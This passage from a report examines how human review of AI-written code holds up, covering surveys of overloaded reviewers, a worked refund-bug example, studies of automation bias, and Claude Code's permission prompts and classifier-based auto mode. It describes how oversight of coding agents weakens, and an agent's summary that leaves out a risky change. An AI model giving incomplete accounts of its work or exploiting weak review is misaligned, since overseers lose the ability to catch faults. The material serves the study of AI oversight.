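Companies that sell software to engineering teams have published similar findings, which deserve less weight because the sellers gain if customers believe they have a bottleneck. Faros AI compared more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams in June 2025. Dubach reports that the teams using AI most heavily finished 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, and that bugs rose by 9%. The comparison can't rule out that teams that adopt AI eagerly were busier to begin with, so the 9% figure is weaker evidence against Chen and Stratton's finding on bugs. Faros AI's sample may also include less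 careful companies, however.

CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing code automatically, analysed 28 million automated runs. Activity rose by 59%, but activity on the main version of the code fell by 7% for the median team, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years. Some of the extra code therefore seems to fail the automatic checks, so it takes little of reviewers' time unless somebody has already read it.

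### What reviewers say

Records show how long a review took but not how closely anyone read. Newman and colleagues asked reviewers directly, starting with interviews of 24 developers at Microsoft. They chose most of these developers because each had commented on more pull requests than almost anyone else in two large repositories. They then based a survey on themes from the interviews and emailed it to 28,130 people chosen at random from those who had recently commented on the company's code. The survey ran from 29 July to 21 August 2026 and produced 2,590 usable responses.

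That is a response rate of 9%, or 6% counting only people who finished. People who are unhappy with review may be more likely to answer a survey about it, while the most overloaded may not have time, so the bias could go either way. Respondents also got different questions, and only about 240 to 320 people answered each question that compared review now with review before AI-assisted coding.

| What reviewers reported | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
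|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Their review was less thorough than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked context they needed | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Review deteriorated most clearly on oversized changes. One interviewee said the reviewer of a large change has to "build all this context" before judging any part of it. Others said many colleagues approve pull requests as a formality. A third of respondents regularly fell short of their own standard, and far more said this had become more common than said it had become less common.

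These answers can be consistent with reviewers spending the same effort per line on large and small changes. A reviewer who spends three times as long on a 600-line change as on a 200-line one may still feel that the review was less thorough, because understanding how the parts fit together can take more than three times the work.

The written descriptions of changes have improved, yet more authors cannot explain what they submitted. Awan found something similar in public repositories, where descriptions became 76.8% longer after agents arrived, by far the largest effect she could link to them. An agent can write a detailed description of a change that its human author has never examined. One interviewee asked authors why they had done something and was told that the AI had done it and they had left it. In other cases the author gave the reviewer's comments to the agent and sent back whatever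 it produced, so the reviewer was coaching the agent.

Reviewers used to decide how closely to read a change partly by who had written it. A senior colleague with a good record got a lighter check. That no longer works well when the reviewer can't tell how much of the code the colleague has read. One interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as if an intern had written it. Closer reading adds work even when the number of changes stays the same.

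An interviewee also described an AI-written fix that solved its intended problem but would have broken the way people view their email almost all of the time. The team noticed this subtle error only after the change had gone in.

The load has worn many reviewers down. Of those who could compare, 56% said that review left them more mentally drained than before, and 24% disagreed. Just over half said they had less patience and focus for it, and 62% said it had become less of a chance to mentor colleagues. One senior reviewer described being "just a pass through" to the code authors' language models. Reviewers were evenly split on whether review still helped them understand the codebase.

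Some of the pressure comes from managers. One interviewee mentioned a performance measure of three merged pull requests a week, and another complained that leaders see how fast AI writes code but don't plan time for review. Authors also pressure reviewers. One interviewee said, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

Newman and colleagues also asked what reviewers now do more than they used to. Of those reviewers, 57% had become more selective about what they looked at within a pull request, 41% more often decided at the start whether to review a change in depth, wait for the author or skip it, and 38% more often held back comments on minor problems. Only 34% had set aside more time. This is closer to rationing than to the extra labour in Chen and Stratton's study, although a reviewer can do both.

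Interviewees complained that pull request authors ignored their comments and kept repeating the same mistakes, but survey respondents said that both problems had become less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the interviewees were senior people with heavy review loads, and one of the two repositories contained a lot of old code that AI handles badly. If so, the average in a survey of all developers can look healthy while the few people a company relies on most are struggling.

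### AI review and the other remedies

Newman and colleagues tested whether respondents found it easier to keep up when they used AI more for review or saw more of its comments. None of the four measures of AI use and exposure was associated with less difficulty, and people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who didn't (a correlation of 0.16).

Developers with too much to read have the strongest reason to try AI review, so their difficulty keeping up may have led them to use it. The result therefore doesn't show that AI review is useless. One interviewee built a review agent because he could have spent eight hours a day on reviews. Among respondents, 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% that it had made them faster. But the result gives managers reason to doubt that buying an AI reviewer will eliminate the backlog. At this company,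 82% of respondents had already used AI for review, yet 56% felt that keeping up had become harder, while 22% felt it had become easier.

Among the other remedies, respondents most often chose ones that require work by the author as one of their top two. Twenty-seven percent chose an expectation that authors review their own changes before submitting them, and 26% chose better information about the author's intent. Fewer chose documenting experienced developers' unwritten knowledge of the code (19%), encouragement from management (16%), or a rule that changes must be ready before anyone requests a review (15%).

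A remedy's popularity depends partly on how many people have seen it in use. Of the respondents, 31% had seen extra reviewers or hours, but only 11% put them in their top two. Only 12% had seen training and sessions for sharing knowledge, yet 10% put them in their top two. A limit on the size of changes was also popular, given that only 18% had seen one. These are opinions about what helped, and Newman and colleagues did not measure whether any of the remedies improved reviews.

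### Changes merged without review

Unreviewed changes are easier to count in public repositories than inside companies because anyone can inspect a public repository's review history. Agarwal and colleagues found that the unreviewed share of agent-written changes had fallen steeply by early 2026, but other counts can differ widely from theirs even when both are correct.

The method of averaging accounts for part of this. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the share for each repository and then averaged the repositories, so that the largest projects would not dominate. Suppose one large project merges 900 agent-written changes, 80% of them unreviewed, and nine small projects merge ten each, 10% of them unreviewed. The average across projects is 17%, which describes a typical project, but 74% of the 990 agent-written changes are unreviewed.

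The choice of pull requests matters just as much. Many studies use AIDev, a public collection of agent-written pull requests. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) started with 33,596 of them, all from repositories starred (GitHub's form of bookmarking) by at least 100 users. It kept only the 7,156 that were closed, had permissive licences, and had a review or comment from somebody other than the creator. That filter makes sense for a study of how people judge agents' work, but it removes the changes that nobody looked at. Other studies of the same collection may keep them.

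The age of the data also matters. In that study, the pull requests from Cursor, one of the agents, came from 13 weeks between May and August 2025, when, by Agarwal and colleagues' measure, more than half of merged agent-written changes went unreviewed. A study of that summer is weak evidence about late 2026, and even the figures for early 2026 are getting old.

Review records don't prove whether anyone read a change. A developer working alone may read the agent's code closely and merge it without a recorded review, and a reviewer may approve code without reading it. So *Who Approved This?* also asked the startup's two engineers privately whether they read every changed line of agent-built pull requests.

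### Faster in public, slower in companies

In every month that Agarwal and colleagues studied, agent-written pull requests were merged faster than human-written ones. Chen and Stratton found that approvals took longer after firms adopted agents. Both can be true, because the first study compares two kinds of change in the same period and the second compares all changes before and after adoption. Suppose every change at a firm took 20 hours to get through review before the firm adopted agents. Afterwards, agent-written changes take 24 hours and human-written ones take 36, because reviewers are busier. If there are equally many of each, the average rises from 20 hours to 30, even though agent-written changes get through faster than human-written ones.

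Measured review speed also depends on which changes a study includes. Agarwal and colleagues timed only merged pull requests, not those that people rejected or abandoned. Teams may also give agents the simplest tasks, and simple changes are quicker to review whoever writes them.

Awan's results are harder to reconcile with Chen and Stratton's, since both studies used a difference-in-differences design. In the public repositories Awan studied, reviews sped up about as much without agents as with them, whereas Chen and Stratton found that agents made reviews much slower. One possible reason is that Awan's comparison group also received AI-written code. Developers can use AI in their own editors and submit the code under their own names, which leaves no agent activity in the repository. If many did, the comparison would miss much of the effect of AI-written code on review times.

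The settings differ too. A firm can tell its engineers to spend more of the week on review, as the firms in Chen and Stratton's study seem to have done. Many maintainers of public projects are volunteers, and nobody can make them do more reviews.

Chen and Stratton's study is the strongest evidence on paid teams at firms that track their engineering, and it points to longer waits and more labour rather than a general collapse into rubber-stamping. It doesn't show that scrutiny held up on the hardest changes. The answers Newman and colleagues collected suggest that many reviewers at one such company feel they are reading less well than they should. An organisation could fit both descriptions, with stable bug counts, a slower queue and tired reviewers who skim the biggest pull requests. None of these studies measured the share of bugs that reviewers catch, so they can't show how much a team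 can skim before bug counts rise.

### Submissions from outside

A company can limit how much its own agents produce, but the maintainers of an open-source project have less control because anyone can propose changes to their code. According to Scientific American, some projects have reported a rise in low-quality AI-driven submissions that take up their core developers' time. A contributor can now produce such a submission in minutes, while a maintainer may need much longer to find out that it is worthless.

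Security reports can create a backlog even when they are correct, because somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else. Finding flaws faster doesn't make software safer until somebody fixes them, and attackers can use a flaw that becomes public before then.

Some organisations have responded to the growth in AI-written code by insisting on human review. Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, and the security nonprofit OWASP require it for every pull request. Both cite security and the need for a person to be responsible. The rule protects users from unread code, but reviewers still have to read all the code.

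At the other extreme, the software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review the code. Newman and colleagues also cite a mid-sized company whose leaders ordered teams to double their output with AI. The review load doubled as well, and AI review largely replaced human review, with less planning than at StrongDM.

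## Checking that reviewers can judge what they are shown

Extra time doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to see a fault. The team has to find out whether its reviewers understand the work, which a short test can show. It then has to send each change to somebody who understands it.

### A refund that looks right

Suppose a customer of the online shop pays €120 for a jacket, a €100 price plus €20 in tax. When she returns it, the double-tax bug makes the refund module subtract the tax from the price instead of adding it, so she gets only €80 back. The coding agent replaces the faulty line with one that adds 20% to the item's price, and the refund becomes €120. All the tests pass, and the agent's summary says that refunds now include tax.

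But the old line used the price recorded on the order, and the new line uses the price in the catalogue. The two prices are the same for most orders, and the team's tests cover only full-price orders. A customer with a half-price voucher pays €60 for the jacket, including tax, and the shop will now refund her €120 if she returns it. Anyone who notices can make €60 this way.

The new line looks correct on its own, but it doesn't fit with the checkout code, which applies the vouchers and isn't shown in the pull request. The agent's summary leaves out both the switch to the catalogue price and the reason for it, so the reviewer has no cue to ask. The passing tests show only that the code handles the cases their author thought of. If the agent wrote the tests too, they probably contain the same mistake.

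The reviewer's knowledge also matters. A developer who has never worked on refunds may not know that the shop stores two prices. If the agent had rewritten the calculation with an unfamiliar library, even a refund expert might struggle to follow it. If company policy requires the head of engineering to approve anything involving money, the approver may be someone who last opened the module three years ago.

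### How many errors people find

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested 35 students, academics and professional developers on three small Java tasks. Each participant wrote one method by hand, produced another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third. After checking that the code passed their tests, the researchers planted small errors, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. They put four in each of the two methods the participant had produced and five in a finished version of the third, which the participant had never seen. Participants then looked for the errors without tools.

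| Code | Errors found | Average time spent | Share of marked lines that were not errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Produced with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

Someone reviewing an agent's pull request is closest to the last row, because they have usually neither written the code nor prompted the AI. Participants spent twice as long on unseen code as on their own and still missed a third of the errors. Their task was also easier than most reviews, with one short method, a clear description and errors that were visible in the code itself. The voucher fault would be harder to find, so the 60% catch rate in the shop's earlier calculations may be too high for faults of that kind.

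The middle row describes the developer who prompted the AI. Using the AI cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15, and finding errors afterwards took only 30 seconds longer than in hand-written code. But these developers missed 20% of the errors, compared with 11.5% in code they had written by hand, so the loss of understanding reduced their accuracy more than their speed. People who copied more of the AI's code were slower to find errors in it. The chatbot ran on a fairly small open model, and nobody used an agent, which would have left participants with even less to do.

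Participants who rated their programming skill one point higher on a five-point scale took about 37% less time per error. Among people with the same self-rated skill, each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time. The second result could be due to the small sample, but it is a reason not to choose reviewers by seniority alone.

More complex code also led developers to accept more incorrect revisions in an experiment by Singh and colleagues, described in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The experimenters asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision, and varied both the complexity of the code and whether the label named a human or an AI as its author. The label had no statistically supported effect.

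Labels saying who wrote a piece of work can still sway people who aren't sure of their judgement. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) gave 111 master's students and 14 professionals a choice between two fixes for each of four real security flaws. After each choice, the experimenters told them that a person had written one fix and an AI the other, although AI had written both. Some participants switched to the supposedly human fix, but most ignored the label. The experiment measured preferences rather than errors found, but it suggests that marking changes as AI-written is no substitute for a reviewer who can judge them.

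Practitioners say they are stricter with AI's work. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 43.9% would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. More than half said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, about twice the share for human-written code. Such reasoning could expose the voucher fault if the reviewer knows that vouchers are a critical case.

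### What developers do when they can't judge the code

Accounts of daily work are less reassuring. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft. The researchers relied on what these developers told them and did not observe them working.

The developers began overseeing the agent before it started work. They set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and planned the work with it, often by splitting a large task into small ones that they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. In the interviews, they talked most about reviewing the result. Some felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because it could alter other parts of the code.

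To cope, they took shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed files and summaries for anything odd. When a library or language was new to them, they trusted the agent. A reviewer who took any of these shortcuts would miss the voucher fault, because the plan to include tax in refunds is sound, the tests pass, nothing looks odd, and someone new to refunds would defer to the agent.

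Trusting the agent with unfamiliar work is the most worrying shortcut, because it removes scrutiny where the reviewer is least likely to notice a mistake. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but they also said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another developer ran the same prompt through two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

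Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary because agents produce too much to check in full. That seems right for a throwaway prototype but is harder to defend for code that handles money. One interviewee read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues' decisions depended on knowing exactly how it behaved.

Many more developers may now be in the Go programmer's position. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft and found that 36.9% described using AI for work that had been beyond their reach. This is a benefit, but a developer who couldn't have written the code is poorly placed to check it, so the team needs a second reviewer who knows the subject.

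### Losing the skill to review

Qualified reviewers may lose the skills they need to judge the work. Programmers learn how a system fails largely by breaking it and working out why, and they get less of that practice when an agent writes and repairs the code. Bodkin and colleagues trace this concern to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee because the overseers' abilities decline.

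The best-known recent test is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised trial from Anthropic's research fellowship. In the trial, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before, and half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

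The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz, compared with about 65% for the others, and was not significantly faster. (Both the paper and Anthropic's summary put the gap at 17%, but the reported difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%.) The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

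Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, the same as the group without AI, and two who generated code and then asked the assistant about it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have done better anyway. Still, the pattern suggests that reviewers can keep learning from agent-written code if they ask questions about it.

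The trial measured how well people learned something new in under an hour. It didn't test whether experienced reviewers lose skills they already have, and Anthropic says the trial leaves open whether the gap would last. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) likewise found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, but that experiment, too, measured short-term learning.

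Some results suggest that using AI does not always erode understanding or skill. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in understanding between people who worked with AI and those who worked without it, though it had only 21 participants. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Skills grew more slowly among users whose practice records suggested heavier reliance on AI, but not among those who had made the teams for elite contests. Contests that ban AI may have selected people who used it to practise more rather than less, so this result does not show that a typical reviewer's skills would be unaffected.

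Better evidence will be hard to get. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the data sets with millions of observations of AI use don't record what people learned, and the experiments that do record it have about a thousand participants at most. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers are losing their skills will have to test them without AI every few months. It could also have each reviewer write some code by hand in the modules they review. Nobody has shown that this prevents skill loss, but it would give reviewers the practice they lose when agents write the code.

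### Officials and managers

Many overseers never had the skill to judge the output. A hospital manager may be responsible for a system that reads brain scans, or an official for a system that assesses benefit claims, without being able to tell whether a particular result is right.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four requirements that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. The overseer needs authority, knowledge, motivation and control over their own actions, which a tired person may lack. Overseers appointed by rank have authority but often lack knowledge, while a junior specialist given the task may have the knowledge but lack the authority.

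The usual answer is to divide the work. In a medical example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects individual reports, the system's designers watch for a decline across many cases, and a compliance officer can require the hospital to retrain the model. A manager who can't read a scan can then ask who checks the reports, how often those reviewers overrule the system, and what happened the last time it was wrong. When managers sign, they should be confirming that a competent person has reviewed the work, because they can't honestly confirm that it is correct.

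Subject knowledge alone doesn't make somebody a good overseer. Faas and colleagues asked experts in computer science and psychology to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Among other things, they wanted to know what their role was and where the AI tended to go wrong.

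### Green's objection and the European rules

Ben Green makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and argues that the policies assume abilities people don't have. In the research he reviews, people defer to bad advice, override good advice and gain little from explanations. Requiring oversight can then do harm, because it makes a flawed algorithm seem safe to use and shifts the blame from the agency that chose it to the employee who was supposed to catch its errors. Green would require agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

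Gaube and colleagues accept much of this. They cite Green on settings where oversight may be humanly impossible, and they warn that poor design can create an illusion of control. But they argue that an overseer's performance depends on training, tools, time and authority, all of which an organisation can change. On this view, studies of people who failed with bad tools and little training don't show that everyone must fail. They also treat human oversight as one safeguard among several, so it doesn't have to catch everything.

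Green's objection also applies less strongly to code than to predictions about people. A reviewer can place an order with a voucher and see what the shop refunds, whereas a judge can't check today whether a defendant will reoffend next year. Participants in the Java experiment found two-thirds of the errors in unfamiliar code, which shows a real but limited ability. The objection is stronger when reviewers can't run such a check or don't know that they should. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable in either case, and an organisation that relies on human review should be able to show that its reviewers can judge the work.

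The European Union's AI Act requires competent overseers but doesn't specify how to test their competence. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act is unclear about how much an overseer has to understand.

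High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, so the shop's coding agent probably falls outside both articles. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the articles would generally apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An organisation should check the current text of the Act for its deadline.

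### Testing a reviewer

A team can test a reviewer on a real change in about 15 minutes. A colleague who knows the module removes the agent's summary from the pull request and sits with the reviewer, who cannot use AI to analyse the code.

1. **Predict what the change will do.** The colleague chooses three cases, at least one of them unusual. For each, the reviewer writes down what the code should do and what it will do, and only then runs it.
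2. **Name something that would make the change unsafe.** "There might be bugs" is too vague. "If this price ignores vouchers, we will refund more than people paid" is specific enough to check, and the reviewer should say where to check it.
3. **Explain the change.** The reviewer tells the colleague what it does, why it does it this way and what else depends on it.
4. **Hand it on if unable.** A reviewer who can't do one of these passes the change to someone who can. If nobody can, the team doesn't merge it. It can ask the agent for a simpler version, or have somebody learn the module first.

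The prediction step is the easiest to mark because running the code checks half of the answer. For the jacket bought for €60 with a voucher, a reviewer who writes that the shop should refund €60 but will refund €120 has found the fault. One who writes €60 for both has misread the code, and running it will expose the mistake. One who writes €120 for both can read the code but doesn't know how the shop treats vouchers, so the result will look correct to them. Only the colleague can spot that last problem, so the colleague has to know the module and choose the cases.

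Explanations are harder to judge. Bodkin and colleagues propose a more formal version for AI companies, the comprehension audit, in which independent experts spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for a piece of research. The researchers may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. The auditors depart from their prepared questions when an answer sounds rehearsed. Each important aspect of the research needs at least one person who knows it, but no one has to know everything. If the team fails, it must pause any release that depends on the work until it has fixed the gap in its knowledge.

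Passing an audit requires a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the research process, and a good grasp of the results. It doesn't require explaining why a model behaves as it does when nobody in the field knows, because every audit of AI research would then fail.

A ban on AI help needs supervision. In an early pilot for their trial, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. They solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens.

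The number of tests depends on how common the problem is. If a share *f* of the work would fail, and the team picks work to test at random, then

*chance of finding at least one failure in n tests = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 random tests give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it is 5%, the team would need 90 tests for the same chance. A small number of random tests can therefore reveal that understanding has broken down across a team, but random testing is a poor way to find a single reviewer who doesn't understand the work. To find that reviewer, the team should test people when they start reviewing a new module or approve something unusually complex.

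### What the test costs

Testing reviewers on every change would take the shop far too much time. With 80 changes a week, 15 minutes from a reviewer and 15 from a colleague on each would take 40 of the 48 hours available for review. Testing them on one change in ten would take four hours. That would leave time to review 88 changes a week instead of 96, and the average time a change spends in review would double from 2.5 working hours to 5. The shop might accept this for a few weeks while it finds out who understands what, then test less often.

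Comprehension audits take more time. If five people attended each 90-minute meeting, 17 audits would take about 128 hours, not counting the auditors' preparation. That would be a fifth of the shop's quarterly review time. A large AI company could spare the time more easily, and it has more to lose from research that nobody understands.

Audits also damage trust. People who expect a bad result to harm their careers will rehearse, bluff or avoid difficult changes. Bodkin and colleagues say results must not lead to discipline or affect performance reviews, and auditors should make allowances for anxiety, disability and people working in a second language. Even with these protections, a failed audit holds up a release, so colleagues will know about it and some pressure will remain.

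When reviewers admit they can't judge a change and pass it on, the work goes to the experts, who are already the scarcest reviewers. The shop's two refund experts can review 32 changes a week between them. If they already handle 28 and colleagues pass them another seven, their backlog will grow by three a week. The shop would do better to submit fewer refund changes until it has trained a third expert than to go back to letting the other reviewers approve them.

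## Testing whether approval has become a formality

A reviewer with enough time and the right knowledge can still approve a change without examining it. An approval is informative only if faulty changes are less likely to be approved than sound ones. If reviewers approve 97% of each, a manager learns nothing from an approval. The team can't calculate these rates from its records, because nobody knows which of the approved changes were faulty. To find out, the team has to plant known errors or ask an expert to re-read approved work.

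### Why reviewers stop looking

Automation bias can develop from good experience with a system. Someone who has checked fifty of an agent's changes and found nothing wrong has some reason to check the next one less closely. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the gap that opens when people rely on a system more than the evidence justifies. Severe failures may be too rare to correct this overreliance.

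People also become less attentive when they have to approve requests repeatedly. A coding agent may ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners about these requests and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

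People probably overstate their own diligence in such surveys. A smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), found that only 3 of 16 participants read prompts carefully, and 13 had clicked "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

Approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows all the code in the script to run.

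### Rare errors are easier to miss

People searching for something also miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage search by Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

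Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer would not become noticeably more common. The service missed a much higher share of these cancers than six radiologists did when they later read all 100 cases in a session where half were cancers.

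*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, but they were no worse at telling targets from harmless items. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. The largest shifts came from the smaller studies, so the average may exaggerate the effect, but its direction was very consistent.

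Feedback after every trial made the shift bigger, probably because it kept confirming that there had been nothing to find. A code reviewer gets similar feedback, but more slowly, whenever an approved change goes live and nothing breaks.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. If they are right, shorter review sessions should help, but if reviewers miss faults mainly because they don't expect them, they need to see faults more often.

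### How a better AI can make review worse

As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, and reviewers may catch a smaller share of those that remain. Suppose the online shop's agents and developers produce ten serious defects per 100 changes and reviewers catch 60% of them, so four escape. Better agents then reduce the ten defects to two. A manager who assumes reviewers still catch 60% expects 0.8 defects per 100 changes to escape, but if the catch rate has fallen to 30%, 1.4 will escape.

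The shop is still much better off than it was with the worse agents. The number of defects that escape review can rise only if the catch rate falls sharply while the agents improve modestly, for instance if defects halve to five and reviewers catch just 15% of them. The larger danger is that the shop keeps relying on review as much as it used to, and therefore lets agents do riskier work. The remaining defects may also be subtle, since the easy mistakes are likely to disappear first.

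All of this evidence comes from studies of letters, luggage and scans, and it may not apply to code, where a defect has no typical appearance. Evidence from permission prompts is a closer comparison.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission by default before running commands or modifying files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company blamed "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, users accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

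Neither figure proves that users weren't paying attention. If 3% of the requests had been dangerous and users had refused exactly those, they would also have approved 97%. Someone can approve a hundred harmless commands and still stop at the one that deletes a database, and 76.6% of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they object when they are reading. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a routine command does, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

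The approval rate also leaves out actions that users had stopped the tool from asking about. 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Anthropic ran a test in which the right answer was known. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and told them that it was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

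These numbers give a rough idea of how little an approval is worth. Suppose one requested action in 100 is dangerous, and people approve 97% of the safe ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. Among the approved actions, about 0.9% are then dangerous, compared with 1% before anybody looked. (The 97% comes from real users and the 86.4% from the testers, so this is only an illustration.)

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than ordinary users. But they also knew they were being assessed, which may have made them more careful. The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but it may also occur because people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt.

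Anthropic responded by asking users for approval less often. It already offered a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can act freely, which cut prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). In March 2026 it introduced auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether riskier actions may go ahead (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user.

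The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their refusals would have raised the total blocked to 943. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a programmer's commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. In the earlier article, Anthropic reported that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real sessions, and warned that the classifier does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

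Company policies can lag behind such changes. InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* quotes Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, as saying that the AI is now the approver, while most governance documents still name a person. An auditor who reads only the policy would conclude that a human checks each action.

### Warning signs in the review record

Planting errors takes effort, so a team will want to look first at the data it already has. Several measures can reveal problems with review, but they can't show that it is working.

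Approval time is the easiest measure to check, by comparing it with the size of the change. If a reviewer approves 400 lines three minutes after opening them, the implied speed is 8,000 lines an hour, which is sixteen times the limit recommended after the Cisco study and too fast for anyone to read code properly. But the reviewer may have read the code earlier on their own machine, or most of the lines may come from a file that a program generates automatically. Long times are even less informative, because the page may stay open while the reviewer is at lunch. Chan and colleagues suggest software that classifies what is on researchers' screens, which would distinguish reading from time away. It would not measure how hard people were thinking, and employees may reasonably object to it.

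Approvals without comments are also ambiguous, since a flawless change needs none and some reviewers prefer to talk to the author directly. A growing share of large changes approved without comments is more worrying. The team should not count comments by AI tools, and should not set a target for how many approvals include comments, since reviewers can meet it by writing "nice work".

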